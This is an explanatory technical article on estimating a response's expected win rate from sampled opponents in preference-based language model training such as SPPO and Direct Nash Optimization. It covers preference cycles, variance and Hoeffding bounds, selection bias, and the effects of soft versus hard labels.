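# Estimating a response's win rate from sampled responses in preference-based training of language models

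## What is a response's expected win rate, and why do some training methods need it?

Developers usually build a large language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. A further stage adjusts it using comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for a person, picks the better of two answers to the same request. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, describes this sequence.

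A response's expected win rate is the probability that a judge would prefer it to a new response from the current model. One family of training methods needs this number because judges compare responses in pairs, while training raises or lowers the probability of each response individually. These methods use the expected win rate to decide which way to change a response's probability, and by how much. They can't observe the win rate directly, so they estimate it from a few sampled responses. The quality of the estimate depends on the number of samples and the kind of verdict the judge gives.

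### Policies and preference probabilities

A user gives the model some text, the prompt, and the model returns more text, the response. The model generates the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For a given prompt, the model in training therefore defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π, or π_t at round t of training. The theory treats each prompt separately, so the formulas can leave the prompt out.

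In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) define the preference probability P(y ≻ y') as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one, and the probability is 0.5 when a response is compared with itself. A preference model is trained to estimate this probability from a prompt and two responses. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to say which response it prefers, then fitting it to human votes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is exactly the share of people who prefer y to y'.

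As an example for the later formulas, suppose the policy can give only three responses to some prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. Judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time, so P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6.

### Why one score per response is not enough

The more common approach fits a reward model, which gives each response y a single score r(y). These scores are usually converted to preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y beats y' is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))) and so depends only on the difference in scores.

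The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the example. A beats B with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. The model multiplies these odds, so A should beat C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90 percent of the time, but it actually wins only 40 percent of the time. No other formula that favours the higher-scoring response would fit either, because the scores would need to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once, which is impossible. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a cycle of the same shape.

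Cycles like this can arise even when every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues construct one from three people who each have a consistent ranking. From best to worst, the first ranks the responses 3, 1, 2; the second 2, 3, 1; and the third 1, 2, 3. If one of them is picked at random, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability two thirds. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), repeated comparisons by a single language model can also form a cycle, because the answers mix several orderings that are each consistent.

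Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labelers whose rankings come from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This doesn't show that cycles are common, since one cycle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy the result. For individual judges, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers to questions, reports three-way cycles at a rate of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles may be near-ties decided by chance. A single score therefore seems to be a fair approximation for most triples of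 responses and a bad one for a minority.

A second argument for working with win rates holds even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give three responses the scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that choose the first response twice as often as the second. Among these, the policy with the highest average score mixes the first two responses. The policy that always gives the third has a lower average score, yet it beats the mixture 50 times out of 99. The margin is tiny, but the example shows that the highest average score and the best chance of winning are different goals once something restricts the policy, as training penalties normally do.

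### The expected win rate

The expected win rate of a response y is the average of its preference probabilities over responses y' from the current policy:

p(y) = Σ π_t(y') · P(y ≻ y'), summing over all responses y'.

For A this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.57. The table has the rest.

| Response | Policy probability | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Expected win rate |
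|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 |

The win rates, weighted by the policy's probabilities, must average one half, which provides a useful check: 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.285 + 0.117 + 0.098 = 0.5. This holds for any policy and any set of preferences, because two independent draws from the same policy are equally likely to win. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) express the same fact in matrix form in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, where the table of preference probabilities plus its transpose is a table of ones.

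A response's win rate depends on the policy it is compared against. Response C would win 60 percent of the time against a policy that always answered A, but only 30 percent against one that always answered B. Swamy and colleagues therefore describe the win rate as a reward that depends on the policy, and it must be recalculated whenever the policy changes. Munos and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry reward model that best fits pairs from a given policy reproduces every response's win rate against that policy, even when preferences are cyclic. But if the true preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, the same model gives wrong win rates against some other policies.

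Horwitz and colleagues object to using the average because a response that part of the population loves and another part strongly dislikes can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. Methods that optimise the average therefore do not favour either one. The methods they set out to improve all use the plain average, and they propose replacing it with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes.

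### The goal: a policy that no other policy beats

When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response. But if policies can randomise, there is always a best policy, in the sense that no other policy beats it more than half the time on average. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that a judge prefers that player's response.

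In the example, the equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to A, 1/6 to B and 1/2 to C. Every response wins half the time against that mixture, so a rival gains nothing by favouring any of them. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium spreads its probability over several responses if and only if no single response beats every other by majority, as is the case here.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium, where the gap is zero. It is the highest win rate any rival achieves against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy gets against any rival. In the example, the best rival to the starting policy always answers A and wins 57 percent of the time, which leaves the starting policy with 43 percent. The gap is therefore 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14.

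### The update and its regression form

A classic way to approach such an equilibrium is the multiplicative-weights update. In each round it multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its win rate:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η p(y)) / Z.

Here η is the step size, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Some papers write η for the inverse of the step size. With η = 1, one round changes the example's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.535, 0.268 and 0.197, and the duality gap falls from 0.14 to 0.12. Response C's probability falls slightly, although its equilibrium probability is one half. As A becomes more common, C's win rate rises from 0.49 to 0.50 and then 0.51 over the first three policies, after which the update starts to increase C's probability.

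Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy competing against itself is enough to reach the equilibrium, because the game is symmetric. The current policy can therefore supply the responses on both sides of the comparison. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that, with a suitably small step size, the duality gap of the average policy over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The individual policies may still circle the equilibrium, because the guarantee covers only their average. It also assumes that the model can carry out each update exactly and that the formula uses the true win rates.

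A language model has no separate dial for the probability of each response. Its parameters are shared, and changing them shifts many responses together. Wu and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of both sides of the update:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η p(y) − log Z.

The left side is the change in the response's log-probability. The right side is a number to aim for, the regression target. Training can now adjust the parameters to make the squared difference between the two as small as possible, averaged over responses from π_t:

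minimise the average of [ log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − (η p(y) − log Z) ]².

If the model can represent the exact update, the minimum is zero and the solution is the multiplicative-weights policy. In the example with η = 1, the targets are about +0.067 for A, −0.113 for B and −0.013 for C. Wu and colleagues replace log Z with the constant η/2. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this substitution is not exact in general. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) cancel log Z by subtracting one response's equation from another's.

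With the constant in place, the target becomes η(p(y) − 1/2). A response that wins more than half the time should gain probability, one that wins less than half the time should lose it, and one that wins exactly half the time should keep the same probability. *S-SPPO* (2026), a recent variant, starts from the same regression on a shifted win rate. Any error in the win rate becomes an error in the target that the model learns to match.

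### Three kinds of label

Computing p(y) requires a value for each comparison, and the judge may supply it in different forms.

A soft label is the preference probability itself, a number between 0 and 1. Preference models produce soft labels, and a perfect preference model would give 0.8 for A against B. Wu and colleagues use PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. For each pair of responses, it outputs a relative strength, which a logistic function turns into a probability.

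A sampled hard label is a random 0 or 1, and its probability of being 1 is the preference probability. For example, if eight in ten annotators prefer A to B, the vote of one randomly chosen annotator is 1 with probability 0.8. The average of many such votes approaches the soft label, and Wu and colleagues define the preference probability as the mean of these votes. Rosset and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the exact probability in practice, and estimate win rates by counting 0/1 verdicts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), one simulator of human feedback provides both kinds of label, returning a single choice between two responses during training and a preference probability during evaluation.

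A thresholded hard label is the preference probability rounded to 0 or 1. It arises when a language-model judge must give a single deterministic verdict, for example by always returning its more probable answer. The label for A against B is then 1, and so is the label for C against A, although the judges split 80 to 20 on the first pair and 60 to 40 on the second. Repeating the comparisons does not reveal this difference, because the verdict never varies. If a language-model judge samples its answers at random, its votes vary as human annotators' votes do, but they reflect the model's own probabilities and not those of a human population. The type of label affects the variance, bias and cost of the estimated win rate.

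### Why the exact sum is out of reach

Computing the exact win rates takes nine multiplications in the three-response example, but a real prompt has far more possible responses. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible sequences of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and each would need a separate call to a preference model or a separate human vote. A training run can instead estimate the win rate from responses sampled from the policy. It generates K responses to a prompt, compares each one it wants to score with M others, called its opponents, and uses the average result in place of p(y).

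## How accurate is a win rate estimated from a few sampled responses?

A win rate estimated from a few opponents depends on which responses the policy happened to produce as opponents. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) call this average over the policy's own samples the main obstacle in practice in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an independent re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization. The practical version of the method avoids the average by having an annotator rate K sampled responses and one from a stronger teacher model, then ranking them by rating instead of win rate. But ratings again give each response a single score, so they cannot reproduce a cycle of preferences. Whether to accept this limitation depends partly on how many opponents a direct estimate needs.

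For now, we assume the judge returns the exact preference probability for every pair, so the choice of opponents is the only source of error. Noisy labels would add to the errors described below.

### The average over M opponents

A training run draws M responses y'₁, …, y'_M from the current policy, independently of one another and of the response y that it wants to score. The estimate is their plain average:

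p̂(y) = (1/M) · Σ P(y ≻ y'_j), summing over the M opponents.

This estimate is unbiased for any M, even with one opponent, meaning that it averages p(y) over many repetitions of the draw. A single estimate can still be well off. In the three-response example, estimating A's win rate from one opponent gives 0.5, 0.8 or 0.4. The true value is 0.57, so even the closest estimate is off by 0.07.

The opponents must come from the policy itself, but common sampling settings change the policy slightly. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p setting of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold about 90 percent of the probability. Wu and colleagues set both to 1.0, which leaves the policy unchanged. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) generate their training responses at temperature 0.7 and top-p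 0.9. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.7 would change their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. C's win rate would rise from 0.49 to just over 0.50, enough to change the direction of its update, and drawing more opponents would not remove this kind of error.

The size of the sampling error depends on how much the preference probability varies from one opponent to the next. Its variance is the average squared distance from p(y), and averaging over M independent opponents divides that variance by M:

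Var[p̂(y)] = Var[P(y ≻ y')] / M ≤ 1/(4M).

The upper limit holds because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. Their variance is 1/4 only if y always beats half of its opponents and always loses to the other half. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of the error.

| Opponents (M) | Largest possible variance | Worst-case standard deviation |
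|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Halving the error in an estimated win rate takes four times as many sampled opponents. With four opponents, the estimate's standard deviation can be as large as 0.25, which is the gap between an average response, with a win rate of 0.5, and one that wins three times out of four.

### How many opponents guarantee a given accuracy

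Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error. It requires only that the opponents are independent and that every preference probability lies between 0 and 1.

Take overestimates first. Write X_j for P(y ≻ y'_j), and let s be any positive number. Hoeffding's lemma states that the average of exp(s(X_j − p(y))) is at most exp(s²/8). Because the opponents are independent, these averages multiply, so the exponential of s times the total error over M opponents averages at most exp(Ms²/8). A positive quantity can reach a threshold with probability no greater than its average divided by that threshold. The chance that the total error reaches Mε is therefore at most exp(Ms²/8 − sMε). The choice s = 4ε makes this limit as small as possible, namely exp(−2Mε²). The same limit applies to underestimates, and adding the two gives

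Pr(|p̂(y) − p(y)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε²).

To keep the chance of such an error below δ, set the right side equal to δ and solve for M:

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating the win rate to within ±0.1 then requires 185 opponents (3.69/0.02, rounded up), and estimating it to within ±0.05 requires 738.

These counts apply to one response. Guaranteeing accuracy for N responses at once means dividing the permitted failure probability among them, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ). Wu and colleagues use about 20,000 prompts with five responses each in one iteration of training. For all 100,000 estimates to be within 0.1, by the formula, each response needs 761 opponents. This is only about four times the count for a single response, because the count grows with the logarithm of N.

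Nan and colleagues use this argument in a convergence proof. Their theoretical algorithm compares each scored response with t opponents in round t. Over T rounds it scores at most N = T(T+1)(T+2)/3 responses, and the proof limits every error in round t to √(ln(16N/δ)/(2t)). With T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit in the last round is still about 0.30, even though each response has 100 opponents. The proof uses 0/1 verdicts instead of exact probabilities, but Hoeffding's inequality covers both because it depends only on the range of the numbers.

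### Why the worst case can be far too pessimistic

Response A is much easier to estimate than these guarantees suggest. Its preference probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and their variance under the policy is

0.5 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.4² − 0.57² = 0.349 − 0.325 = 0.024.

The estimate therefore has variance 0.024/M, about a tenth of the worst case. The next table gives the corresponding figures for all three responses. Its last two columns use 95 percent confidence and the normal approximation, which treats the error of an average as bell-shaped.

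| Response | True win rate | Variance with one opponent | Opponents for ±0.1 | Opponents to get the right side of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.024 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.041 | 16 | 10 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.017 | 7 | 458 |

The normal approximation is rough for so few opponents, but for A it is conservative. Summing the probabilities of all possible sets of ten opponents shows that the estimate falls within 0.1 of the true win rate about 97 percent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 opponents because it also applies to a response that always beats half of its opponents and always loses to the rest.

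The last column matters because the update raises responses with win rates above one half and lowers those with win rates below it. C has the smallest variance of the three, but its direction is the hardest to determine because its win rate is only 0.01 below one half. With four opponents, C's estimate is below one half 43 percent of the time, above it 39 percent of the time, and exactly one half otherwise. A's estimate is on the correct side of one half 75 percent of the time.

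How close a real training run comes to the worst-case variance depends on the judge. The variance for a response with win rate p is at most p(1 − p), which it reaches when every preference probability is 0 or 1. *S-SPPO* reports that the preference model PairRM often gives probabilities near 0 or 1 even when two responses mean almost the same thing. With such a judge, a response that wins about half the time has nearly the worst-case variance, while one that wins 95 percent of the time has a variance below 0.05. The sampled opponents also provide an estimate of the variance, but it is crude when there are only four or five of them.

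### Comparing two responses against the same opponents

Some methods, such as Direct Nash Optimization, need the difference between two win rates more than either win rate alone. Nan and colleagues' training loss also contains a difference of two estimates. The difference can be estimated by comparing both responses with the same M opponents or by drawing M separate opponents for each.

With separate opponents, the errors are independent and their variances add. With shared opponents, the variance of the difference for responses y and z is

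( Var[P(y ≻ y')] + Var[P(z ≻ y')] − 2 Cov[P(y ≻ y'), P(z ≻ y')] ) / M.

The covariance is positive if opponents that are hard for y also tend to be hard for z. An unusually strong set of opponents then lowers both estimates, and much of that error cancels in the difference. This happens when preferences are nearly transitive, meaning they contain few cycles and mostly follow one ranking.

In the cyclic example, sharing opponents makes the comparison of A with C less precise. A beats B 80 percent of the time, but C beats B only 30 percent of the time, so each B among the shared opponents raises A's estimate and lowers C's. The difference between A's and C's preference probabilities is 0.5 against B and −0.1 against either of the others. The variance of the estimated difference in win rate is 0.076/M with shared opponents, compared with 0.041/M with separate ones.

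The result reverses if we change just one number and have A beat C about 90 percent of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. A's advantage over C is then nearly the same against every opponent, between 0.40 and 0.50, so sharing removes almost all of the error.

| Comparison | True difference | Variance × M, shared opponents | Variance × M, separate opponents |
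|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.18 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| A − C | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| B − C | −0.10 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| A − C, if A beats C 90% of the time | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.055 |

Sharing opponents seems the better default if most triples of responses are free of cycles, as the cycle rates of 5 to 15 percent in LFQA-HP-1M suggest. It also requires the policy to generate only M opponents instead of 2M. A run that has already generated 2M opponents can compare both responses with all of them, which takes twice as many comparisons. The variance of the estimated difference in win rate is then never higher than with M separate opponents each, even for cyclic preferences, because the variance of a difference cannot exceed twice the sum of the two variances.

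The main algorithm in Nan and colleagues draws one set of opponents per round and scores every response against it, while the version in their proof draws a new set for each response. The Hoeffding guarantee holds either way, because it comes from bounding the error for each response separately and adding up the failure probabilities, which is valid whether or not the errors are independent.

### How SPPO scores each response against its own batch

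Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, does not draw a separate set of opponents. It generates K responses to a prompt and uses the whole batch to score each of them:

p̂(y_i) = (1/K) · Σ P(y_i ≻ y_k), summing over k = 1, …, K.

The sum includes k = i, where the response is compared with itself and scores 0.5. If the policy in the example produces A three times, B once and C once, each A scores (3 × 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/5 = 0.54, B scores 0.36 and C scores 0.52. The true win rates are 0.57, 0.39 and 0.49, so the estimate wrongly puts C above 0.5.

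The five scores average exactly one half in every batch because the two sides of each comparison add up to one. SPPO therefore measures a response relative to the other responses in its batch. A good response in an unusually good batch receives a low score, and nothing else in the batch can correct for this.

The self-comparison pulls every score toward one half. Let q(y_i) be the average over the other K − 1 responses. Before any selection, q is an ordinary unbiased estimate with M = K − 1 opponents. SPPO's estimate combines it with the guaranteed tie:

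p̂(y_i) = ((K − 1)/K) · q(y_i) + (1/K) · ½.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p̂(y_i) − ½ = ((K − 1)/K) · (q(y_i) − ½).

So the margin, the distance from one half, is multiplied by (K − 1)/K on average. It keeps 80 percent of its size with five responses and half with two. For A, SPPO's estimate with K = 5 averages 0.556 instead of 0.57. The shrinkage disappears as K grows, which fits Wu and colleagues' informal remark that a very large K recovers the exact objective.

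The true win rate includes ties between separately sampled copies of the same text. The policy in the example answers A half the time, so a fresh opponent for A is often another A. Comparing a response with itself adds one more tie, regardless of how likely the response is. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so for them this is usually the only exact tie in the batch.

In SPPO the regression target is η(p̂ − ½), so multiplying the margin by (K − 1)/K has the same effect as multiplying the step size η by (K − 1)/K. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. With K = 5, their targets equal those from an estimate without the self-comparison at η = 800. Tuning η can therefore fully compensate for the shrinkage.

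The shrinkage can make the estimate more accurate. For A with K = 5, it reduces the variance from 0.0060 to 0.0039 and adds a squared bias of 0.0002, so the typical error falls from 0.078 to 0.064. In general, the reduction in variance at K = 5 outweighs the squared bias as long as the true win rate is within 1.5 single-opponent standard deviations of 0.5.

The self-comparison does matter when researchers copy or compare settings. *S-SPPO* describes its estimate as an average against all other sampled responses, but its formula sums over all K responses, including the one being scored, and divides by K. Following the description instead of the formula would make the margins 25 percent larger at the same η.

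A similar problem affects experiments that vary K. Wu and colleagues test a version with K = 2, in which they still generate five responses and pick the best and the worst. They then estimate each one's win rate from that pair alone. For the better response y_w and the worse response y_l, the estimate is

p̂(y_w) = (½ + P(y_w ≻ y_l)) / 2.

Reducing K from 5 to 2 leaves fewer opponents and lowers the factor (K − 1)/K from 0.8 to 0.5, which reduces the effective step size unless η rises to compensate. The best response's only real opponent is then the worst response in the batch.

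### What happens when training keeps only the best and the worst

Wu and colleagues mention training SPPO on all K responses as a straightforward choice, but in their experiments they keep two out of five, to match earlier methods that train on one pair per prompt. They pick the responses with the highest and lowest average relative strength according to PairRM. *S-SPPO* selects its pairs the same way.

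This selection biases the estimates, because the same comparisons are used both to choose which responses to keep and to estimate how good they are. A response can score highest because it is good or because the other responses in the batch happened to be ones it could beat, so its score can overstate its quality.

The clearest case is a strict order, in which every response always beats those ranked below it. The best of five then beats the other four. Its score is 1.0 without the self-comparison and (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9 with it. Its true win rate is the share of the policy's responses that rank below it. For a randomly drawn response, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as long as no single response has much probability. The probability that all five shares fall below u is u⁵, so the largest of them averages

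∫₀¹ (1 − u⁵) du = 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

SPPO therefore overestimates the best response's win rate by 0.07 on average, and an estimate without the self-comparison overestimates it by 0.17. Both underestimate the worst response's win rate by the same amounts. The K = 2 version gives the best response a win rate of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, which is too low because halving the margin more than offsets the selection bias.

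With a strict order, the combined effect still only changes the margin's scale. For every rank in the batch, SPPO's margin is (K + 1)/K times the average true margin, or 1.2 times when K = 5. A smaller η would correct this, but the factor depends on the preferences, which differ from prompt to prompt.

At the other extreme, preferences have no order, and one coin flip per pair of responses decides which of the two always wins. Wu and colleagues use this case to justify replacing log Z with η/2. Every response then has a true win rate of one half, and a correct target would leave its probability unchanged. But the best of five sampled responses still wins 3.3 of its four comparisons on average, which SPPO converts into a score of 0.76. The selected scores are therefore badly wrong under the same assumption that supports the constant η/2.

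The three-response example lies between these extremes. The figures in the table are averages over all possible batches of five, assuming the run keeps the response with the highest estimated win rate.

| Preferences, K = 5 | True win rate of the top response | Score without self-comparison | SPPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Coin flip for each pair | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
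| Three-response example | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The averages for the three-response example hide some updates in the wrong direction. The top response is B in 5 percent of batches and C in another 14 percent. Both have true win rates below one half, so in nearly a fifth of batches the selected "best" response is one whose probability the exact update would reduce. SPPO raises that response's probability in nearly all of these batches. A rare exception is a batch of five copies of C, where C's score is exactly one half and the target is zero.

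When the comparisons are used to choose which response to keep, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to that response's estimated win rate, because the rest of the batch are no longer independent opponents for it. The inequality requires the response to be chosen before it is compared with its opponents.

### Scoring with held-out opponents

Scoring the selected responses against new opponents removes the selection bias. The run generates K responses, compares them with one another and keeps the best and the worst. It then draws M more responses from the same policy and estimates both win rates using only comparisons against these new responses. Because the new opponents did not influence the selection, the estimates are unbiased for the responses kept, and the variance formula and the Hoeffding counts apply again.

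Nan and colleagues separate scored responses from opponents. Their theoretical algorithm fixes the set of responses to score before it draws any opponents, and the proof relies on this order. Their practical version generates two responses per prompt and four additional opponents from the current policy. It trains on every prompt, without choosing a best and worst response from a larger batch. Their experiments do not show how much the separate opponents contribute, because the method also differs from competing methods in other ways, including how it explores.

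Held-out opponents require extra generations and comparisons, and an estimate from only a few of them can be less accurate than the biased score it replaces. For the best of five responses under a strict order, four held-out opponents give an unbiased estimate with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.17, whereas SPPO's fixed score of 0.9 has a typical error of 0.16, including its bias. Five held-out opponents make the two errors about equal. With coin-flip preferences, four held-out opponents do slightly better than the fixed score, with a typical error of 0.25 against 0.28. The main advantage of held-out opponents is that the errors are independent from prompt to prompt and average zero, while selection systematically exaggerates the scores of the responses that a run keeps.

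Two alternatives give the same protection with less computation. Training on all K responses avoids the bias without new comparisons because it involves no selection. A method that needs a pair can split the batch in two, choose a response within each half, and score it against the other half. Every response then serves as both a candidate and a held-out opponent. However, each choice comes from fewer candidates, so the selected responses differ less in quality than the best and worst of the whole batch.

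## What changes when hard labels replace soft probabilities?

Human annotators give hard labels, meaning yes/no verdicts, and so do most language-model judges unless someone reads out their internal probabilities. Replacing exact preference probabilities with sampled hard labels, such as individual annotators' votes, leaves the estimated win rate unbiased but makes it noisier. Replacing them with thresholded hard labels, which are the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, makes the estimate converge to the wrong number.

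### Sampled verdicts add noise but no bias

Suppose a run draws M random opponents for response y and, for each one, asks a randomly chosen annotator which response is better. For a given opponent y', the verdict (1 if the annotator prefers y, 0 otherwise) has expected value P(y ≻ y'). The average of P(y ≻ y') over all opponents is the win rate p(y), so the mean of the M verdicts is still an unbiased estimate of p(y).

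The variance now has two sources, because both the opponent and the verdict are random. The law of total variance separates them: the variance of V is the variance of its average for each opponent, plus the average of its variance for each opponent. For a given opponent, V is 1 with probability P, so its average is P and its variance is P(1 − P). This gives

Var[V] = Var[P] + E[P(1 − P)],

where E means the average over opponents. The first term is the variance that soft labels already have, and the second is what the annotator's randomness adds. The sum simplifies. Var[P] equals E[P²] − p², and E[P(1 − P)] equals p − E[P²], so the E[P²] terms cancel and leave p(1 − p). With M opponents and one verdict on each, the variance of the estimated win rate is p(1 − p)/M.

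The next table applies this to the three-response example, where the policy samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last two columns use 95 percent confidence and the normal approximation.

| Response | Variance, one soft label | Variance, one sampled verdict | Sampled verdicts worth one soft label | Opponents for ±0.1, soft | Opponents for ±0.1, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
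| A | 0.024 | 0.245 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| B | 0.041 | 0.238 | 6 | 16 | 92 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.250 | 15 | 7 | 96 |

One soft label for A gives about as much information as ten sampled verdicts. With four soft labels, A's estimate is on the correct side of one half 75 percent of the time. With four sampled verdicts, it is on the correct side 42 percent of the time, on the wrong side 22 percent of the time, and exactly one half the rest of the time.

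A's ratio is partly due to the small number of possible responses. Half of A's opponents are copies of A, and a verdict between two identical texts is a coin flip. A run that scores copies as 0.5 instead needs only about five sampled verdicts to match one soft label. Long responses almost never repeat, so this saving is rare in practice.

A soft label is never worse than a sampled verdict from the same judge, since the variance that sampling adds, E[P(1 − P)], cannot be negative. How much better it is depends on how divided the judges are. If nearly everyone agrees on every pair, P is close to 0 or 1, this term is close to 0, and a single verdict is nearly as informative as the soft label. If every opponent is an even match, each soft label is exactly 0.5, which equals the win rate, while each verdict is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

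### One verdict on many opponents, or several on a few?

Several annotators can also judge the same pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a paper on training with soft labels, gives the average of their votes as one way to estimate such a label. If each of M opponents receives R independent verdicts, the average verdict on one opponent has variance Var[P] + E[P(1 − P)]/R. Averaging over the M opponents gives

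Var[p̂(y)] = Var[P]/M + E[P(1 − P)]/(MR).

The second term depends only on the total number of verdicts, MR, while the first depends only on the number of opponents, M. For a fixed total, the variance is therefore lowest when every verdict uses a new opponent (R = 1). If A receives 20 verdicts, the standard deviation of its estimated win rate is 0.11 with 20 opponents judged once each, 0.13 with four opponents judged five times each, and 0.19 with one opponent judged 20 times.

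The same structure appears in research on evaluating models. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges, splits the noise in a benchmark score into three parts, which shrink with the number of test scenarios, generated responses, and judgments, respectively. More data at one level also reduces the noise at the levels below it, but not above. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that differences between questions account for about 80 percent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. With a fixed number of model calls, moving calls from repetition to new questions and prompt wordings roughly halves the error.

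The argument for fresh opponents assumes that generating them costs little. Suppose that generating one costs g and one verdict costs v. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

R = √( (g/v) · E[P(1 − P)] / Var[P] ).

For A, the ratio of the two variance terms is about 9.2. If generating an opponent costs as much as a verdict, the best choice is about three verdicts per opponent. A second verdict on the same opponent is worthwhile for A when a new opponent costs more than about 22 percent as much as a verdict. Human verdicts cost far more than generated text, so one verdict per opponent is nearly always right with annotators. Repeats can be worthwhile with a small, fast judge, but less so when several responses are scored against the same opponents, because they share the generation cost.

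Repeats also make sense when the set of pairs is fixed in advance. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats this case as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses each query based on the results so far. It queries the item whose verdicts have the largest variance relative to the number of queries already made on it, since equal allocation wastes queries on easy items. This rule aims to make the worst single estimate as accurate as possible. A win rate needs only the average over opponents, where errors on individual pairs partly cancel. Even so, if a run has spare verdicts and no new opponents, close pairs should get more of them. The best number of verdicts is proportional to √(P(1 − P)), so an evenly matched pair should get five for every three on a pair that splits 90 to 10.

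### Thresholded labels measure a different quantity

With more and more opponents, the average of thresholded labels converges to

h(y) = the share of opponents that y beats more often than not, with exact ties counted as half.

The table compares h with the true win rate in the three-response example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Response | True win rate | Average thresholded label | Bias |
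|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.60 | +0.11 |

Thresholding ranks C above A and reverses the direction of C's update. With a step size of 1 and the constant η/2 in place of log Z, C's regression target changes from −0.01 to +0.10. This happens mainly because thresholding counts C's 60 percent chance of beating A, the policy's most common response, as a certain win, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to C's score. Thresholding also reduces C's 30 percent chance against B to zero, but B is less common, so this subtracts only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In general, thresholding overrates responses that narrowly beat common opponents and lose heavily to rare ones. The bias can approach one half. For example, a response that beats every opponent 51 percent of the time has a true win rate of about 0.51 but an average thresholded label of about 1.

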